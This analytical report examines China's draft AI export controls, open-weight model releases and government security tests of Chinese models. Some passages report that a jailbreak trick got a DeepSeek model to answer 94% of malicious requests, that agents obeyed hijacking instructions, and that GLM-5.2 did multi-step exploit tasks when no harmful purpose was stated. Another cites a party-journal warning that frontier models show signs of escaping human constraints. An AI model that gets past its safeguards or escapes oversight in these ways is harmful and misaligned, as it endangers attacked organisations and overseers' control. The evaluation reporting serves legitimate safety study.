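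The list covers much more than hacking. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) describes entries on chip design, systems that link 10,000 or more AI chips into one cluster, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. One entry covers technology that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once with a set level of speed and consistency. Another covers agents that can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools.

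### Three tests for a restricted model

Large models have their own entry. As Rong explains, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. Its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

A model's training data could also bring it under the controls, whatever its size. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for models trained on "important data". Chinese law defines core data as information that bears on national security, vital parts of the economy or major public interests.

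The compute threshold matches the one in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and January 2025 export rule. CCID Think Tank (2025), a government research institute, translated the export rule's main provisions in May 2025, hoping to help Chinese departments. The ministries may have borrowed the number, though by 2026 it was also a common round figure for a very large model.

Chinese models will probably reach the size threshold before the threshold for training operations. Most of the largest ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their weights for each token, and only that share counts when estimating training operations. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 60 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens (the last two figures are invented).

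$$C \approx 6 \times (6 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

That is about 11% of the compute threshold, although the model is 40% over the size threshold. Size is a poor guide to danger, since the total number of weights is partly an engineering choice. A developer could stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights that was nearly as good.

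The top-ten test would cover such a model if it was good enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which puts it under the size limit, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten. If American companies released ten better models, a Chinese model would drop out of the top ten without having changed. The test can still apply while China trails, because a country three months behind can easily have several models in the top ten.

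### Easier terms for open weights

The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For future open releases, companies can get an automatic licence, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar* (2026).

An automatic licence is normally one that officials grant to anyone who files the right information. The commerce ministry aims to let companies "basically" export as soon as they have reported. Under China's general rules, an ordinary application to export restricted technology goes through two stages, and officials have up to 30 working days for the first and 15 for the second.

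The ministry controls other ways of taking a model abroad only if they move restricted technology from China to another country. Hosted access falls outside the controls because it doesn't move the technology. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device also don't count as exports of model technology. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get the automatic licence because the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable.

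Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it meets the size test regardless of what its training required or where it ranks. The controls would not cover it, because Moonshot has already published those weights. If the draft becomes law as written and Moonshot then finishes a new model of the same size, that model would also meet the size test, but its weights would not yet be published.

| What Moonshot does with the new model | Treatment under the draft |
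|---|---|
| Sells hosted access to foreigners | No export licence |
| Runs it in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs it, unpublished, on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it for a foreign customer after publishing the weights | Outside the controls |

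Moonshot could therefore release the model openly more easily than it could sell it to a bank in Singapore. The American rule of January 2025 had the same result, which is hard to explain as a response to fears of misuse. The Chinese draft makes more sense if Beijing wants the country's models to spread but doesn't want a foreign company to get exclusive access to one.

Rong applies the tests to other models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both exceed 2 trillion weights, and TMTPost's *Ten-Trillion-Parameter Models Are Destined for a Cage* puts Qwen's total at 3.5 trillion. Alibaba has published a version of its model, and DeepSeek has published V4-Pro under the MIT licence, so the draft would not affect either in practice. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed and would need a licence to transfer it abroad.

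The Chinese draft sets fixed thresholds for size and compute, which makes it stricter on this point than the American rule, whose threshold would have risen as developers published larger models. ERNIE 5.0 would stay restricted until officials changed the catalogue, even if every rival published a better model.

### What officials could still decide

The commerce ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were outdated or no longer advanced, and it has done so before. In December 2022, it published a draft revision that proposed deleting 32 entries and adding seven, but it did not issue the final catalogue until 21 December 2023, almost a year later. A smaller revision took about six months in 2025. A top-ten model can become ordinary in that time, so the promise will have little effect on AI unless officials revise the list much faster than before.

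The promise is also evidence about motive, though weaker evidence than it seems. A government guarding an advantage has no reason to control technology that is no longer advanced, while one worried about danger might keep controlling old hacking tools because they still work. But a government worried about danger might also drop those controls if equally good tools were available elsewhere, because the controls would no longer protect anybody.

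Officials keep the most discretion over the automatic licence. The word "basically" allows exceptions, and the ministry has not explained what a company must submit or when officials could refuse. Officials would also have to choose a ranking for the top-ten test, and one that listed every version of every American model could leave few places for Chinese models.

The automatic licence eases the rules for restricted technology, but Liu Hongmei told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export banned technology at all. If a general-purpose model can write and alter malicious code, officials could treat it as ordinary model technology, which the developer could publish almost immediately, or as banned technology, which would have to stay in China. The ministry's example refers to technology for generating malicious code, which suggests specialised tools. However, the strongest general models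 can also generate such code, and an official could cite that ability to stop a release.

Officials can also intervene through the rules on training data, since the state defines which data are important. They can extend the registration duty to new kinds of transfer just by giving notice. None of these powers singles out open weights, but together they would let Beijing slow a particular release without announcing a new policy.

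Yuyuan Tantian says China relies on objective technical measures, whereas American rules treat countries differently. The draft's thresholds are largely objective and technical. But the commerce ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, so a customer's country will make some difference.

### TikTok and Manus

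Beijing had used the catalogue before to stop a foreign takeover. In August 2020, President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, while buyers were negotiating, the commerce and science ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added technology that recommends content based on user data, which TikTok relies on. ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell its algorithm, and that sale never happened. When a mostly American-owned company took over the American business in January 2026, ByteDance kept the algorithm and licensed it to the new owner.

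TikTok's algorithm was widely thought to be among the best of its kind, so the 2020 revision did protect a technology in which a Chinese company led. But ByteDance had been ahead for years, and the ministries acted only when a foreign government tried to force a sale. They didn't stop TikTok from serving foreign users. The October 2026 draft similarly leaves hosted access unrestricted and controls who can obtain the technology itself.

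A more recent case was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up launched in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and Chinese ministries began to investigate less than two weeks later. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

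Rong thinks Manus strongly influenced the new controls. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank at a Shanghai university, had mocked the company's strategy as "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that it washed off its Chinese origin before the sale. New rules on outward investment, which took effect on 1 July, covered companies moving people and shares abroad. The October list specifies which technology those companies are not allowed to take with them, and the registration duty expressly covers technology whose owner becomes foreign.

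Rong's explanation fits the form of the rules better than a fear of open weights does. But it is incomplete, because a dispute over one start-up doesn't explain why officials discussed limits on open models in the summer. Anthropic announced Mythos in the same month that Beijing blocked the Manus sale, and the AsiaOne report describes Beijing as worried about what such models could do in cyberattacks. If officials began drafting in the first half of the year, both events could have influenced them, and the dates don't show which mattered more.

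### What companies did after 16 October

Chinese developers kept publishing. On 20 October DeepSeek released the internal software it uses to run its models efficiently, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Open Release and Overseas Licensing* (2026). Z.ai had made the weights of GLM-5.3 public by 22 October, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports. The model built working attacks on Firefox, yet the government allowed its release in the same week that it proposed controls on flaw-finding technology.

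DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, became the first companies known to have completed the new registration. Yuyuan Tantian reported this within a week of the ministries' announcement. According to MiniMax's 23 October notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, which National Business Daily's *MiniMax Has Completed Its Technology Export Registration* (2026) reproduces, MiniMax's registration covered both open publication and licensing abroad for several models it had recently released or expected to release.

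MiniMax's notice shows that at least one company treats publishing weights as an export it must register. Before 16 October, a Chinese company could post its weights online without telling the commerce ministry. The ministry now hears about some models before the public does. However, the form is poorly suited to open weights, because a company that publishes them can't know who will receive them or in which countries.

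Yuyuan Tantian told companies to carry on with business "as usual", according to the translation in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Some people in the industry were pleased to have a procedure at all. In Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas* (2026), the founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said that small companies had previously guessed where the legal limits were and held back to be safe. A brokerage analyst expected foreign customers to trust Chinese models more. Both are anonymous and have an interest in optimism, but the founder's point about guesswork is plausible, because a clear rule can lead a cautious company to publish more.

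The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. It was the strongest open model in the world, and a top-ten test would plainly cover it. If the registration duty had been a quiet instruction to keep the best models in China, officials would have stopped this release.

The comment period ended eleven days later. By early December no final list had appeared, so the registration duty still applied while the bans and licences remained proposals. If this revision takes as long as the one that began in 2022, the final list will appear in autumn 2027.

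### Has China begun to tighten?

The third prediction was that a state tightens after it overtakes its rivals. In open weights, China overtook the United States in December 2024. Its government then encouraged open release for 22 months before it required registration, and it still sets easier terms for open release than for private transfers. In general capability, China was about three months behind when the ministries wrote the draft, so any tightening came before it had overtaken its rivals. That is one of the results that would count against the prediction.

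The rank explanation also fits poorly with a comparison to the United States. In December 2026 an American company could publish its best model without telling anyone, whereas a Chinese company with a comparable model had to register first. China was behind overall but had the stricter rule for open weights, even if the rule required little more than a form.

A defender of the claim can reply that China is tightening early because it expects to lead. Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, offers some support for this. It says that China used to be mostly on the defensive against foreign technology blockades, and that managing its own technology has become a new problem as it moves toward the frontier in more fields. This is close to the rank explanation. The top-ten test also fits that explanation, because it would cover more Chinese models as China's position improved. The summer's discussions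 show that officials at least considered keeping the most capable models at home.

The solar entries are another argument for the view that states restrict more where they lead. China dominates the manufacture of solar panels, and in explaining the solar controls, the ministry tells exporters of the listed technology to apply for licences and does not offer automatic ones. In AI, where China is behind, it offers automatic licences for open release. However, companies usually transfer solar technology with factory equipment they sell to one buyer, and they do not commonly publish it. The difference in terms may reflect how the two industries work as much as how China ranks in them.

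The other interpretation is that Beijing wants to control transfers but leave open publication alone. Registration is required mainly for sales, licences and changes of ownership. The precedents are TikTok and Manus, where a foreign buyer would have obtained technology that other companies couldn't get. Publishing a model gives no buyer exclusive control, and it brings China the users and influence that its officials have wanted for years. Chinese laboratories also have commercial reasons to publish, and a strict rule would have hurt their business.

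This second interpretation fits the record better so far. It explains why the draft restricts publication less than a private sale, which is hard to explain by either a wish to protect a lead or a fear of misuse. It also fits what happened to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. By early December, neither the malicious-code ban, the clearest sign of concern about danger, nor the top-ten test, the clearest sign of concern about rank, had stopped an open release.

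The controls may have been partly a bargaining tool. Rong describes the list as strengthening China's position in international talks on AI, and the ministries published it only weeks after Xi's visit to the United States, where the two governments agreed to cut some tariffs and start a dialogue on AI. Lightly applied controls are useful in such talks because officials can tighten them later without writing a new law. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned in the China Money Network report that Washington might retaliate.

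That possibility is the main reason to take the early-tightening interpretation seriously. China has not restricted open weights, but it has built a system it could use to restrict them. The first open model that officials refuse or delay will show more about their motives than the draft does. If they stop a model that can write exploits but allow an equally capable one that can't, danger will be the more likely motive. If they stop both, and China has caught up with the United States by then, the third prediction will have its first good evidence.

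## Which events have changed a government's stance, and which could

China published its draft controls six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, while the United States had acted against Anthropic's models after about two months. The table gives each delay as the number of days from an event becoming public to the next government measure that could plausibly be a response. Where no measure followed, the count stops at 5 December 2026.

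| Event | What it showed | Who acted | Days | Instrument | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | General models could reach the mass market | EU, 8 December 2023 | 373 | Deal on the AI Act | Heavier duties for the strongest models |
| Reports on Llama, 1 November 2024 | Chinese military researchers had adapted an American model | United States, 13 January 2025 | 73 | Export rule | Exempt |
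| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | A Chinese open model nearly matched o1 | United States, 23 July 2025 | 184 | AI Action Plan | Encouraged |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | A closed model was unusually good at hacking | United States, 12 June 2026 | 66 | Licence directive | None |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | The same | China, 16 October 2026 | 192 | Registration duty and draft controls | Covered, on easier terms |
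| Fable shutdown, 12 June 2026 | Washington could cut foreigners off from a hosted model | Neither France nor the UAE | 176 so far | None | None |
| Kimi K3 tests, 23 July 2026 | A Chinese model would help with attacks but trailed American ones | United States, 4 August 2026 | 12 | Voluntary review of new models | Exempt |
| British warning, 24 November 2026 | AI-assisted attacks had risen since September | Nobody | 11 so far | Advice on defence | None |

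An event that came before a government action didn't necessarily cause it. The Kimi K3 tests can't have prompted the American review, because President Trump had ordered it seven weeks earlier. The plan came 184 days after R1 mostly because Trump gave officials 180 days to write it. The 66-day gap between Mythos and the directive is misleading, because the directive came three days after Anthropic released Fable to the public and was based on evidence about Fable's safeguards.

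It is also easy to find an event before any policy. Suppose notable AI events happen at random, about once every 30 days (an invented rate). The chance that at least one falls within the 66 days before a given policy is

$$1 - e^{-66/30} \approx 0.89$$

Someone looking for a cause would therefore find a candidate about nine times in ten, even if officials had ignored every event. A reason given by the government, or a measure whose content matches the event, is better evidence. The June directive provides such evidence because it named the two models whose abilities worried officials. The evidence for the EU's law is weaker. The Parliament proposed the law's duties for foundation models after ChatGPT's release, but European governments were already discussing general-purpose models before then.

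### Misuse

The Llama case should have given a leading state that wanted to protect its advantage a strong reason to restrict open weights. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and support decisions about operations. That is very little data for the field, and Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. The researchers did not say whether the army was using the tool.

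Military researchers from a rival state had used Llama, Meta's open model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta had no practical way to enforce those terms on someone who already held the weights. Three days after the report of this use, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The US government still did not restrict the publication of open weights.

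Criminal hacking became a more serious test in autumn 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen such a rise since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said attackers were using software that directs an AI model through an intrusion, much of it written for security professionals who test their clients' defences. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", middlemen who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

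A limit on open weights would do nothing about the resellers, and without knowing how many attackers use each route, we can't say how much the open models contribute. The agency also said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks were faster and cheaper, and the tools searched more thoroughly than people do. Under NTIA's 2024 test, extra speed and scale can count as marginal risk even if the method is old. For now, the tools are noisy enough that defenders can detect them fairly easily.

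The FBI issued two warnings. The first, which ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reported on 17 November, concerned Artex, the attack software that the NCSC saw most often. Artex is open-source software, not a set of model weights. In the second warning, on 5 December, the FBI said that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). It did not identify the attackers.

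Neither government had tightened its rules on open weights by that date. The FBI told organisations to find weaknesses and watch their networks. The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) also explains how organisations can protect themselves. On 1 December, the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told them that progress in frontier models had changed their risks. Defensive advice makes sense in the short run because attackers already have the current open models.

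Incidents can also give governments a reason not to restrict open models. A Lawfare essay argues against an American ban on foreign open models, using the case of a company that investigated an attack with an open model run on its own machines. The model helped staff work out in hours instead of days what the intruder had touched, and the company didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone.

### What government tests found

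CAISI, the American testing centre, has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common trick to get past refusals, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

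The hijacking result is a reason for an American company not to use DeepSeek's models, but a much weaker reason for anyone to stop DeepSeek publishing them, because hijacking mainly harms the user. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also presented the results as a warning against using the models, saying they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He added that American AI dominated, so the government was using a test of the models' dangers to claim a national lead as well.

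Later tests found stronger Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that June, was closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its general abilities matched those of an American model from December and its hacking abilities those of one from February. On these tests the gap was smaller in hacking than overall, the reverse of what Epoch AI found for GLM-5.3 in October.

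CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers used known tricks. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that required it to develop an exploit over many steps and stated no malicious purpose. A safeguard that depends mainly on how a request is worded won't stop an attacker who hides their purpose.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed published test of a Chinese open model's hacking ability. It came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights.

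One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model scores points for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier report, so differences of two or three points between reports probably mean little.

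The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI had also used in its own study. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

The averages may understate the danger from Kimi K3, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

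$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Repeated attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that one run on this simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models it tested. But ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, and the simulation has no active defenders, who might detect failed attempts on a real network.

For a criminal without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is also smaller than these scores suggest. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure everything they could do, and the public doesn't get those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However, the institutes called their results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

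None of these tests led to a known limit on publishing weights. Britain and the United States could not block a release in Beijing, and the Chinese government, which could, allowed it. American talk of restrictions was mostly about using Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

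### What would move Beijing

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), a China scholar at Stanford, argues that Beijing must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because it could have stopped their release and didn't. He expects officials to intervene only when a security risk that they can't reduce by other means outweighs the economic and reputational benefits.

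The first is political control. Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to change its policy out of fear that open models will help dissidents, though foreigners often predict this. People in China must verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, and the state monitors what they do there. A dissident with a private copy of a model would still have to reach other people through those platforms. Running the strongest models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

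Hacking is a more likely reason for Beijing to change its stance. A Chinese model that caused a disaster abroad could damage the country's reputation, and Webster recalls the accusations over Covid. But Chinese systems were already very vulnerable to the United States, so another hacking tool may not make Beijing feel much more threatened. Using a model for hacking also takes skill and plenty of computing power. Officials would have to judge whether some group has the skills, money and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model. Webster doesn't know whether such a group exists.

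A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might also change Chinese officials' minds. But instead of banning open weights, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. These measures might not work well on open weights, but they could decide that the measures were enough.

Webster's last point is that China is a fast follower, so if advanced models produce some unexpected danger, American companies will probably encounter it first. Beijing can then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. This gives a trailing state a reason to stay open that is unrelated to weakening its rival.

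The argument depends on how quickly Beijing can respond. Webster used an estimate that Chinese open models were about six months behind, but by December the general gap was about three months. The formal controls came 192 days after Mythos. If officials needed that long again, a Chinese company could publish an equally dangerous model about three months before the rule arrived. Officials can act much faster against a single company, as when they began investigating the Manus sale within two weeks, but they would still have to recognise the danger in time. Some dangers may also appear first in open models, because anyone can modify them, and China leads in open models.

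Others expect Beijing to restrict open models sooner. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, who thinks that as open models approach Mythos's capabilities, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile. It adds that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, so they may misjudge a model and allow a release they later regret.

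In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* compiled forecasts from four ChinaTalk writers of what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. They considered three outcomes: the company publishes the weights with little interference, the state gives trusted organisations access first, or the state keeps the model secret. None gave publication more than a 45% chance. Three rated staged access as the most likely outcome, or tied for most likely, at 45% to 65%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought secrecy was most likely, at 45%, because China has a long history of hidden strategic projects and a frontier model is easier to hide than a factory.

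Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, makes the strongest argument against Webster in that discussion. He argues that many groups each benefit a little from openness, for example through good publicity abroad, while the harm falls on powerful security agencies that don't want everyone to have good hacking tools. He and Webster disagree mainly about how much a new tool would worry those agencies. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't settle this, because Moonshot weakened the model's ability to write exploits before publishing it. The release partly fits two scenarios, since the public got the weights but not the model's full hacking ability.

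### Loss of control

All the risks above involve a person misusing a model. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, described a different kind of risk in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

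The concern had some basis in events. In his September report, Martin says that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. These were American models, as the fast-follower argument would predict. If China's leaders came to share the concern raised in the essay, they would have a reason to restrict open weights whether China was leading or trailing, because nobody can switch off copies running on other people's machines.

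The party journal essay makes a future restriction easier to justify, but it doesn't show that one is coming. It isn't a regulation, and it can't have caused the controls that the ministries had drafted by October. Chinese leaders have also long paired development with security, as Xi did in his July speech.

### Early signs in the four states

In the UAE, pressure from Washington could change policy more easily than a domestic incident, because the country's data centres depend on American chip licences. If an attack involved an Emirati model, the American government could make new chip licences conditional on keeping strong models closed. Losing access to chips or to American hosted models would instead favour openness by making national open models more valuable. Observers can easily check whether MBZUAI releases the training data and code it promised for its largest K2 Horizon model,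 and whether new model licences again require permission to sell hosted access, as Falcon 180B's did.

Tighter rules for France would most likely come through the EU. Attackers used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October, according to Martin's November report. If the Commission used its power to add a smaller open model to the AI Act's systemic-risk group, that would be a clear early sign of tightening. An American cut-off longer than June's would strengthen French support for domestic models, but Paris could meet that need with Mistral's closed models. If France required developers to publish their weights in exchange for public money, that would be the clearest sign of a move toward openness.

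The United States has reacted differently to foreign and domestic models. If investigators traced an attack to a Chinese open model, the first response would probably be sanctions or limits on the model's use, which could help American open developers. An attack with an American open model would put more pressure on the exemption from review. Government tests of American open models before release are therefore worth watching for, since they could start without a new law.

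American support could also grow if a Chinese open release took the overall lead, which would be a bigger shock than R1. Hedlin notes that the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative already promotes open models. He wants agencies to prefer American open models when they need models they can run and adapt themselves. He also argues that the United States would negotiate safety rules with China more credibly if it had its own frontier open models that the rules would cover. Larger budgets for the initiative, or purchasing rules that favour American open models, would suggest that the government is moving from encouraging open models to funding them.

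In China, the event most likely to bring restrictions is a damaging attack on domestic systems using a Chinese open model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warn that one misuse "could end openness altogether". A narrower response from Beijing is more plausible. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who thinks a major incident could stop the most advanced open releases without ending all of them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also suggests that officials may sort open models into levels with different rules. An American open model that overtook Kimi would give Beijing a reason to relax restrictions, because holding back Chinese weights would then protect less and drive users away from Chinese companies.

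Informal pressure on Chinese companies would be hard to see, but it might delay the release of weights. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of announcing the model, and it published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after the first independent reviews. A wait of several months for its next flagship would be suspicious, especially if other Chinese developers also stopped releasing weights. A single delay would be weaker evidence, since Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for its own safety work and then published it.
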